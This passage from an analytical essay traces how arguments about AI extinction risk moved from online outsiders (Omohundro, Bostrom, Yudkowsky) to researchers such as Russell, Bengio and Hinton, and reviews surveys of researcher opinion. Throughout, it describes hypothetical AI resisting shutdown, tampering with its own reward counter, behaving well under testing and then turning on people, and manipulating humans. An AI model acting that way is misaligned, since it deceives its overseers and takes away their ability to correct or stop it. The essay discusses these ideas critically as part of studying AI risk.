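Bostrom developed Omohundro's idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that the same few intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals. His list included surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and gaining more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that nobody would say people have a drive to file tax returns, though most file them to avoid trouble.

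He also argued that modest goals may not help. Suppose an AI wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but if the AI has nothing else to do and loses nothing by checking, it has no reason to stop. Minsky, an AI insider, had already made a similar point about a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, and turns the Earth into computers to help with the proof.

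In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) thought it nearly certain that an AI *could* develop the tendencies Omohundro described, but argued that the claim that it very probably *would* needs more assumptions. Human beings have goals, yet many turn down powerful careers, and some avoid becoming more rational. Omohundro had also relied on a theorem that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in circles. Omohundro inferred that an AI would make its preferences consistent until it behaved as if it were maximising a single score. But as Armstrong and colleagues observed, people are exploitable in theory and seldom lose much in practice, so the pressure to become perfectly consistent may be weak.

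That verdict seems right for the argument as it stood. The argument gave designers a good reason to look for such behaviour, but did not show that they would find it in most systems. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell raised a further objection in 2012, when he explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. Among other things, he thought people might build advanced AI as a tool that answers questions and has no goals of its own in the world. This would avoid the problem if people were content with tools, but a system that carries out a plan as well as suggesting it has obvious commercial appeal.

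### Why values are hard to specify

Wiener had already said that the purpose people put into a machine might not be the one they want. In a 2007 essay on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky tried to explain why it is so hard to specify the right one. He imagined a device that brings about whatever outcome its user describes. A man whose mother is in a burning building asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. He could have added that she should be alive, and then that she should be uninjured, but there would always be another condition he had not thought to mention.

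Yudkowsky argued that people care about many things at once and leave most of them unstated. A machine that searches hard for the best way to meet a description can change anything the description leaves out, and will often change it drastically if that helps meet the description even slightly better. With ordinary tools, we see the mistake and correct it, but if Omohundro was right, a sufficiently capable machine would have a reason to prevent the correction.

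Omohundro's chess robot can also go wrong in a simpler way. It presumably keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its designers tell it to make that number as large as possible, it can change the number without playing chess. He compared this to rats that press a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and stop eating. His remedy was to define the goal as an outcome in the world, which brings back the difficulty of describing that outcome.

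In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The idea is attractive, but nobody knew how to write the program, or whether different people's wishes would agree once extrapolated. The more practical response is to let a machine learn human values from examples, much as programs learn to recognise cats without a definition of a cat. This makes the original complaint about written descriptions less pressing, but what the machine learns may still match human values in familiar situations and differ from them in new ones.

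Bostrom put these arguments together in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and developed a possibility he had raised in the 2012 paper. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people while it is weak, because that is the best way to get more digits, and turn on them once doing so would get it more. If so, good behaviour during testing is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. This was probably the most important addition to Wiener, who had imagined machines whose faults would show up too quickly for anyone to react, but had not considered machines with a reason to hide their faults.

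### Hanson against Yudkowsky

These writers agreed much less about how suddenly the danger would arrive. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008, in posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that plans to develop tools that help improve one another, keep the improvements secret, and emerge only when it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team produced the mouse, video conferencing and a working system of linked documents. Despite this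 large head start, the tools never made the team radically more productive. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

Hanson reasoned that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He also listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leaked information and shared standards keep competitors close together, and he thought both had grown more important since early human history. So a small team, or a single machine, should find it hard to improve in isolation. Good's argument depends on each round of improvement bringing a large enough gain, but the gains might soon shrink for a machine cut off from everyone else's discoveries.

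Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list but thought it was missing recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its ability to produce more. Engelbart's tools helped his team a little but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be improving its own ability to design. Yudkowsky thought the right comparison was with the arrival of human brains, after which one species came to dominate the others, and that farming was too small an innovation to be a useful guide.

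In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether general AI will transform society are much more about the history and future of technological change than about the technology itself. The opening posts of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky fit this well. The two had read much the same things but disagreed about whether Engelbart or the human brain was the better precedent, and no experiment available in 2008 could have settled the question. Since then, several companies have stayed fairly close together at the front of AI development, which favours Hanson's view so far. Yudkowsky's claim is harder to judge because it was mainly about machines that do most of the work of improving themselves.

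Their disagreement matters for judging the group because it shows that Hanson was not simply following a guru, like the followers in Goldman's example. Hanson agreed that machines might transform the world. He expected economic growth to jump again, as it had with farming and industry, perhaps after people learned to copy human brains into computers. They disagreed about whether one machine or team would pull far ahead, and so about how much everyone else should worry about its goals.

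### The AI researchers' panel

The field's most formal reply came just after this debate. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI listed 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz. Many of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975.

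Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. Horvitz and Selman also thought the parallel with the biologists of 1975 was limited, because the biologists had faced a sudden new ability, whereas AI researchers openly found their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

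The panel's members were well qualified and had spent months on the subject, so their answer deserves more weight than the silence of the 1960s. How much more is unclear, because the interim report gives their conclusion on an intelligence explosion without the reasoning. The report discusses the futurist Ray Kurzweil, popular films and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and AAAI names Good and Vinge as sources of the concern. Neither document mentions Omohundro's argument, though he had presented it to a conference of AI researchers a year earlier. The panel may have considered the argument and found it weak, but its published reply mostly addresses a story about machines rising up, which was not what Omohundro had described.

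The members still saw value in studying how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, so as to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and work out how likely the different versions were. In December 2009 the third edition of the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky for the first time. AAAI later returned to the subject. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) introduces a discussion of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) in which Horvitz and Russell both took part.

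### How far outside they were

"Outsider" describes Yudkowsky well. He had no academic post and no recognised research in AI when he began, and a textbook cited him only after he had been writing for more than a decade. Bostrom was a respected philosopher but had no recognised work on building AI. One could call him a neighbouring expert, since his main arguments concern rationality and goals, which philosophers study. He had no special standing on how quickly engineers might build such a machine.

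The outsider label fits some of the others badly. Hanson had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist. Omohundro, who made one of the central arguments in the "outsiders' case", had a technical career in the field and had taught computer science at the University of Illinois. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with expertise in mathematics and machine learning, but say he had none in philosophy, on which much of his argument depends.

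Shane Legg is the clearest exception. He took part in discussions on SL4 and wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), under Marcus Hutter, a leading theorist of general AI. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In an interview published on LessWrong in 2011, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. At least one working AI researcher therefore took the warning seriously three years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared. Legg's view can't count as independent, though, because he had been part of these discussions for years.

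The same difficulty affects the writers themselves. Carl Shulman was the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's 2005 experiment. He also suggested additions to Omohundro's paper, wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate, and appears in the footnotes of Bostrom's 2012 paper. Bostrom credited Omohundro with pioneering work on instrumental goals and quoted Yudkowsky on the mistake of expecting aliens to want what humans want. None of this is improper, but it makes agreement among Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom closer to one carefully discussed opinion than to three separate ones.

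### From the forums into the companies

The forums also helped to create the companies whose products they warned about. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began matching donations to the Singularity Institute in late 2005. Legg and Hassabis met him through the institute's 2010 conference, where they both spoke, and he became an early investor in DeepMind. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, which covers a history of DeepMind, reports that Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was so contrarian, and that by late 2012 he had stopped adding to it because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was on a 2011 call in which Karnofsky and the donor Jaan Tallinn discussed the institute's work.

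In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in general AI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, writes that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize, but Altman said only that it was possible Yudkowsky would at some point deserve the peace prize. Altman may also have been teasing an opponent, and he had an interest in presenting his company as an outgrowth of concern about safety. Still, his claim about Yudkowsky's influence is plausible, because someone who reads that superintelligence could be the most important invention in history may decide to stop it, or to make sure that the right people build it first. Good had drawn a similar lesson in 1965.

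In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how these ideas spread in later years. According to a summary by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, they found that overlapping communities had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Some members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Others came from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, or from the study of threats to human survival. The researchers looked at four activities that keep the community going: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. These activities support one another. For example, a student might find the forums through a university club, take career advice from the same network, and then join an AI company and share the arguments with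 colleagues there.

Every academic field recruits students and gives prizes, so none of this makes the ideas false. But a reader may mistake a forecast, a research paper and a prize-winning essay for three separate confirmations, when their authors may have read the same posts and applied to the same funders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related complaint that by building their own intellectual world, these researchers shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. In their 2014 review of Omohundro, Armstrong and colleagues found real weaknesses in his argument, as good critics should, but they also thanked the Singularity Institute, Bostrom and the LessWrong community for their help.

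Ahmed and colleagues also found that members had spread into the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* credits the culture they describe with driving much of today's research and policymaking. This makes later counts of AI researchers who share the concern harder to interpret, because some of them went into AI after the forums had persuaded them. The views of people who had made their names in AI by other routes are more informative.

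## How Russell, Bengio and Hinton came to the concern

Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were all established AI researchers before anyone could have recruited them through a mailing list. Russell became a professor at Berkeley in the mid-1980s and later co-wrote the standard textbook. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections. Russell began warning about AI risk in 2013. Hinton and Bengio did so in 2023, when AI systems were far more capable.

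### Russell's unanswered question

Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) that his question came from David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist causes consternation by asking a panel of eminent critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them. It struck Russell that one could ask the leaders of AI what would happen if they succeeded. His textbook with Peter Norvig, first published in 1995, ends with a section on this question that mentions good and bad outcomes but reaches no firm conclusion. He said in Quanta Magazine's *Stuart Russell on the Future of A.I* that people in the field weren't really thinking about success, probably because it was too far away. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most of his colleagues were not interested.

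Russell was asking the question about five years before Yudkowsky founded his institute. He decided only much later that the answer might be terrible. He writes that by 2010 many people, mostly outsiders, had begun to think superhuman AI might be a bad thing. By 2013 he thought the question was possibly the most important one facing humanity.

On 9 August 2013 (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015), Russell chaired a panel in Beijing at one of the field's main conferences. The slides for his talk, *The Future of AI*, quote Good's line about the last invention and add that success would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. Bryson, who was on the panel, writes in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (2013) that the hall was full, though the panellists had wondered whether anyone would come on a Friday afternoon. They argued about whether humanity ever faces threats to its existence, and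 Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car, was extremely optimistic. Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute was also on the panel, so Russell was in contact with the outsiders from the start of his campaign.

Russell also knew their arguments. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* predates Bostrom's *Superintelligence* by some months. According to these notes, Russell thought Bostrom's paperclip argument applied whether programmers wrote down a machine's goal or taught it through rewards. He also described the people who had worried about advanced machines for years as a fringe that usually lacked strong technical credentials, so he had evidently judged the argument separately from the people who made it. His own reason for raising the subject then was that progress had sped up in many parts of AI and even marginal improvements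 could now earn a company billions.

Russell proposed that machines should try to achieve their users' objectives while remaining unsure what those objectives are. He told de Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*, that the idea began on the Paris Metro, while he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. The music made him think that the purpose of AI must be to improve the quality of human experience, and that an AI doesn't know what that is. He came to believe that the whole field had made a mistake in building machines to achieve fixed objectives.

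A small calculation shows why this might help with the off switch. Suppose a machine is considering an action with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

- If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the action and leaves the switch to an owner who knows what they want, the owner stops it in the bad case, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

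Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to resist the switch because it was certain of its goal, whereas Russell's machine does best by leaving the switch alone. But if the owner chooses wrongly with probability *e*, the value of asking falls to 6 − 10*e*, so the machine does better to ignore the owner when the error rate is above 40%. The advantage of asking also disappears once the machine is sure what its owner wants, whether or not it is right. De Quetteville reports Russell describing his principles as guarantees, which seems too strong unless somebody can ensure that the owner is reliable enough and the machine stays uncertain.

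Russell did not convince everyone who worked on neural networks. David Krueger, who joined Bengio's laboratory in Montreal as a master's student in 2013, remembers colleagues dismissing Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the methods that came before machine learning. Although Russell was an insider in AI as a whole, he could still look like an outsider to the people building the systems that would soon dominate the field. Others listened to him because of who he was. Judea Pearl, another eminent AI researcher, wrote in an endorsement of *Human Compatible* that the book had made him a convert, and contrasted Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists". Yet *Book review: Human Compatible* (2020), on the blog Slate Star Codex, observes that Russell's book contains all the strange scenarios and somehow makes them sound normal.

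### Bengio's eight years of disagreement

Krueger had gone to Montreal already worried that AI might cause human extinction, and hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry. He recalls that when newspapers covered Bostrom's book, Bengio blamed the fuss on people reading too much science fiction. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the danger. He then sent the interview to the laboratory's mailing list, along with an article criticising a January 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks. Krueger objected, and the thread ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from him and 11 from Bengio.

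In his first email, which he published in 2026, Krueger quoted a passage from the research agenda that accompanied the letter. The passage gave Omohundro's argument about AI systems resisting being switched off, so Bengio had the chance to consider it eight years before he changed his mind. Krueger remembers Bengio replying, in conversations around this time, that whales have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that more computing power automatically brings more intelligence, but it doesn't address what goals a superintelligent machine would have.

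Krueger is an interested party. He is the founding head of Evitable, a nonprofit that exists to help society confront the risks of AI, according to the text introducing Krueger (2026), *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*. He has also called for immediate action to slow or pause AI development, in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee. He therefore has good reason to remember his opponents' arguments as weak. But his email was written at the time, so it is better evidence than his memory of conversations.

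In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio says he had accepted the usual arguments for setting the danger aside. He thought it was good that some people studied AI safety and was content to carry on with his own work. He read and assessed Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019, and later endorsed it as essential reading. The book made him more aware of the danger, and he understood the argument intellectually, but he did not change course. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them.

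When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more struck by how well it worked. GPT-4, released the following March, was clearly better at reasoning, although as far as he could tell its makers had changed little except the scale and the data. His own research gave him another reason for concern, one that a philosopher would not have had. For over two years he had been developing a new way to train large neural networks that might supply the deliberate reasoning they still lacked. If it worked, human-level AI could be close. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio says he cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. He attaches 90% confidence to the new range in the essay and 95% in the FAQ, so these figures are best read as approximate.

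The FAQ also contains a formula that helps to explain why a new date could matter so much. Bengio considers four statements:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** given A, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** given A, someone will give one instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
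- **D:** even if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

Suppose, for illustration, that B, C and D each have a probability of one half. The risk is then below 1% if A has a probability of 2%, and about 19% if A has a probability of 50%. A person could therefore have accepted everything Russell wrote about misaligned machines in 2019, done nothing about it, and become alarmed in 2023 after changing their mind only about A.

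Russell would not have waited for the danger to be close before acting on it. He liked to imagine an alien civilisation writing to say that it would arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity replying with an out-of-office message. More recently he said, in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, that the case "isn't about imminence". Bengio carried on with his research when he expected human-level AI on a broadly similar timescale. They seem to have disagreed less about the facts than about how soon to act on a distant danger.

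In March 2023 Bengio signed a letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Many of his worries at the time were about people misusing AI, for example to undermine elections. He says he then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He thinks he had been calm earlier partly to protect himself, because it is painful to suspect that one's life's work might do great harm. He adds that biases probably still affect his thinking.

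### Hinton and the sharing of knowledge

Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023, at 75, to speak more freely. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that he told a conference at MIT that week he had recently changed his mind about how well these systems could reason. He thought they would learn to manipulate people from every novel ever written and everything by Machiavelli, and could get us to pull levers even if they couldn't pull them themselves. Vinge had reached much the same conclusion about his confined machine in 1993, but he based it on the machine's speed of thought, whereas Hinton pointed to the text real systems were already being trained on.

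Hinton's more original argument was about how machines learn. Bengio summarises it from a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May. Many copies of one neural network can each study different material. Because the copies are identical, they can then exchange the changes in their connection strengths, so every copy gains what each has learned. People instead have to put what they know into words, and speech carries about 39 bits a second. At that speed, reciting a trillion connection strengths of 16 bits each would take about 13,000 years.

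The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, since a short sentence can pass on an idea that took somebody years to work out, but the advantage would still be very large. Hinton concluded that once machines use the same principles of learning as people, they will automatically become superhuman. Good had reached a similar conclusion by supposing that machines would redesign themselves. Hinton's version is less speculative because it needs only computers that learn in parallel, as existing systems do.

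It is also only half of an argument for loss of control, because it leaves open what the machines would do with their advantage. Hinton had been gloomy about that for years. In 2015 *The New Yorker* reported a conversation with Bostrom in which Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. He also remarked that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he did not expect AI of that kind before 2070. These remarks don't quite fit Krueger's recollection that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all played down the danger in those years, unless thinking it remote counts as playing it down. They suggest that the biggest change in Hinton's view in 2023, as in Bengio's, was in how soon he expected such AI.

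Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade there, particularly after Google forced out the researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020. She was mainly concerned about harms such as discrimination, not extinction. Still, Hinton gave his warning at an age when it could hardly damage his career. But if anything, he had a financial reason to stay quiet, because he had invested in Cohere, an AI company whose chief executive called talk of an extinction-level event unproductive.

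### The statement of May 2023

In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 article for *New Scientist*, Krueger was still asking why so many researchers dismissed the danger. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement calling on the world to make it a priority to reduce the danger that AI causes human extinction, as with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies.

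Krueger told the Canadian committee that he had initiated the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names only one organiser, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks. The two accounts are compatible, since one person can propose a statement and another organise it. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that the organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed it.

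More than 350 people had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* by the day it came out, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Norvig and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Shane Legg, who had been worried since his days on SL4, and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel in 2009, also signed. Horvitz did not necessarily reverse himself by signing, since one can think a disaster unlikely and still want governments to give it priority, as most people do with nuclear war.

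The statement gives no probability or date for extinction and doesn't explain how it would happen. Hendrycks told Roose that he had kept it short to unite experts who might disagree about the particular risks or the remedies. Its brevity made it easy to sign but hard to interpret. One reader commenting on the LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier partly took back his signature. Schneier had apparently focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction".

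Hendrycks also described the statement as a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had worried in private. Krueger told the committee that for most of his time in the field the subject was taboo and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Both men want the concern to look widespread, but fear of ridicule would explain how so many names appeared so quickly. It would also mean that the field's earlier silence was a poor guide to what researchers thought, and that fewer of them had changed their minds that spring than the signatures suggest. The 350 signatories also didn't decide independently, since signing was less risky once Hinton's name was on the list.

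### What the outsiders supplied

Bengio's history is close to a test of what changed his mind. He encountered the argument in 2015 and again, from a respected colleague, in 2019, but it barely moved him either time. Then he used ChatGPT, and within a few months he was calling for a pause. New AI systems clearly triggered his change of mind, and Hinton's account suggests they triggered his too.

But the machines cannot be the whole cause, because LeCun and Andrew Ng saw the same systems and remained unconvinced. Someone impressed by a chatbot might just as easily worry about jobs or propaganda, as many people did. To conclude that people could not switch off a very capable machine, a person needs an argument about goals. Bengio had come across that argument in Russell's book before he found it in the AI safety literature. Russell had taken part of it from Bostrom, though the idea of a machine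 that achieves the wrong purpose goes back to Wiener. The sceptics are therefore largely right that the goals argument reached the field's leaders from outside. Hinton is a partial exception, because his argument about sharing knowledge came from his understanding of computers and brains, and his pessimism about control was more a general observation than a version of Omohundro's reasoning.

In his slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell discusses paperclips, instrumental goals, "boxing" (sealing an AI off from the world) and "oracle AI" (one that only answers questions), all familiar terms on the forums. He also mentions King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, which are much older, and inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning technique in which a machine observes someone's behaviour and works out what they are trying to achieve. His use of the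 forums' terms confirms that he had read the outsiders or talked to them, but it doesn't show that he believed anything because they did. Hanson, for example, used the word "foom" while disagreeing with Yudkowsky.

The outsiders also made it awkward for researchers to say nothing. Krueger thinks his colleagues engaged with the subject in 2014 and 2015 only because press coverage of Bostrom's book forced them to defend themselves. That fits Bengio's radio appearance, though Russell had spoken to a full hall in Beijing a year before the book came out. Such pressure is not evidence that a warning is true, but it led Bengio to state his reasons for calm. The main one was that human-level AI was a long way off, and when he stopped believing that, he had much less reason to be calm.

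### How much a second witness adds

A short calculation shows how much a second warning loses when it is not independent of the first. The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. Suppose the chance that a danger is real is 10% before anyone speaks. An expert would warn about it 60% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not, so a warning is three times likelier if the danger is real. After one warning, the probability is

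(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%.

If a second expert of the same kind gives the same warning independently, it becomes

(0.10 × 0.60²) / (0.10 × 0.60² + 0.90 × 0.20²) = 0.036 / 0.072 = 50%.

Now suppose the second expert simply copies the first half the time, and otherwise judges independently. Once the first has warned, the second will warn with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80 if the danger is real, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60 if it is not. The two are now quite close, so the second warning tells us little:

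(0.10 × 0.60 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.048 / 0.156 ≈ 31%.

Being persuaded by another expert is different from copying one. A second expert might learn of the danger entirely from the first but be strongly inclined to reject the idea, endorsing it 30% of the time if it were true and only 5% of the time if it were false. That endorsement would raise the probability from 25% to 67%, more than the independent expert's did. Its weight depends on how likely the second expert would have been to agree if the warning had been wrong. Bengio resisted for eight years and had his life's work to defend, so he is much more like this reluctant expert than a copier. But he changed his mind mostly because of how soon the machines might arrive, which is only weak evidence about what goals they would have.

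TIME quotes Bengio as saying that he and Hinton came to very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". This is plausible, since Bengio signed the letter in March, before Hinton spoke out. But they could still have made the same mistake, because Hinton had been Bengio's mentor, they had spent decades on the same methods, and they were reacting to the same few products. If ChatGPT's fluency had misled one of them about how near human-level AI was, it would probably have misled the other.

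Hinton and Bengio had first-hand knowledge of the speed of progress that the outsiders lacked, and events so far have favoured their revised estimates over their old ones. By September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described breathtaking advances within a single year in what AI systems did by themselves, in hacking and in speeding up AI research. Their agreement that people could lose control of AI is weaker as independent confirmation, because much of the reasoning behind it came from the small group of writers who had been making the case for years.

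## How far AI researchers agree

Some researchers of similar standing to Russell, Bengio and Hinton disagree with them. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has dismissed the danger for years. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines through rewards, refused when Bengio asked him to sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Brownell (2023) reports in *Doom, Inc* that Sutton had looked for an argument in the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found only scenarios that struck him as implausible.

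Surveys are a better guide to what the field thinks than a count of famous names. They suggest that a large minority of AI researchers take the possibility of human extinction seriously, but that few consider it their main worry.

### What researchers answer when asked

The best-known survey dates from October 2023, when AI Impacts questioned people who had recently published at six leading AI venues and received 2,778 replies. It asked some of them how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median of the 1,321 answers was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

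AI Impacts put differently worded versions of the question to other random groups of respondents. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

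The researchers also judged a version of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median researcher gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median researcher gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of overtaking them at every task.

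Few AI researchers in a University College London (UCL) survey named existential risk as their main worry about AI, but no single worry was common. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 3,718 researchers who were asked in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers and alignment or control in another 4%, so up to 7.4% of these researchers were worried about something close to the subject of the warning. About as many worried most about jobs, and the most frequent worry, malicious use, came up in only 10.6% of answers.

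Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) therefore has a misleading title. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fake news, which already exists. The same article reports another survey, by a researcher named Field, which found that 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. If that is typical, most researchers have never come across Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument under that name, so their opinions about extinction, whether calm or worried, are not judgments of it.

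Most of the people invited to these surveys did not reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives response rates of 15% for its own survey and 4% for UCL's. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who opened the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4.3%.

If researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to something as bad as extinction were twice as likely as their colleagues to reply to AI Impacts, their share of the replies would be 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is their true share of the field. A 38% share of the replies would then mean a true share of about 23%, and 51% would mean about 34%. So even quite a strong bias would leave roughly a quarter to a third of the field in this group. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they could compare had replied at similar rates, though nobody can check the opinions of people who never answered.

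Selection can be much stronger when people choose to attend an event. Before a public discussion of AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%.

The survey's wording has also drawn criticism. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, complained that AI Impacts had written its questions as if the existential-risk view were correct. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Their open question avoids this problem, but it can't show how many people have a particular worry if it isn't their greatest. They also have a view of their own, and present their result as a corrective to the attention AI safety gives to speculative risks.

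Both surveys predate much progress. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that UCL's came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some later evidence is available, but on different questions. In a survey of 475 people for AAAI's 2025 panel, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement by AI researchers, acknowledges that experts disagree on how likely loss of control is.

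The newest survey suggests more concern. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In UCL's 2024 survey, about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible. The questions differ too much to measure a change, and some researchers may want to slow down because of jobs. Still, the new result makes it unlikely that the field as a whole thinks everything is under control.

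The 2023 figures remain the usual benchmark for the probability of extinction itself. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares them with answers from 241 AI models, almost all of which gave loss of control as the most likely cause. The models learned from what people have written on the subject, so their agreement, like that of the followers of Goldman's guru, adds little evidence.

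### What a probability of extinction means

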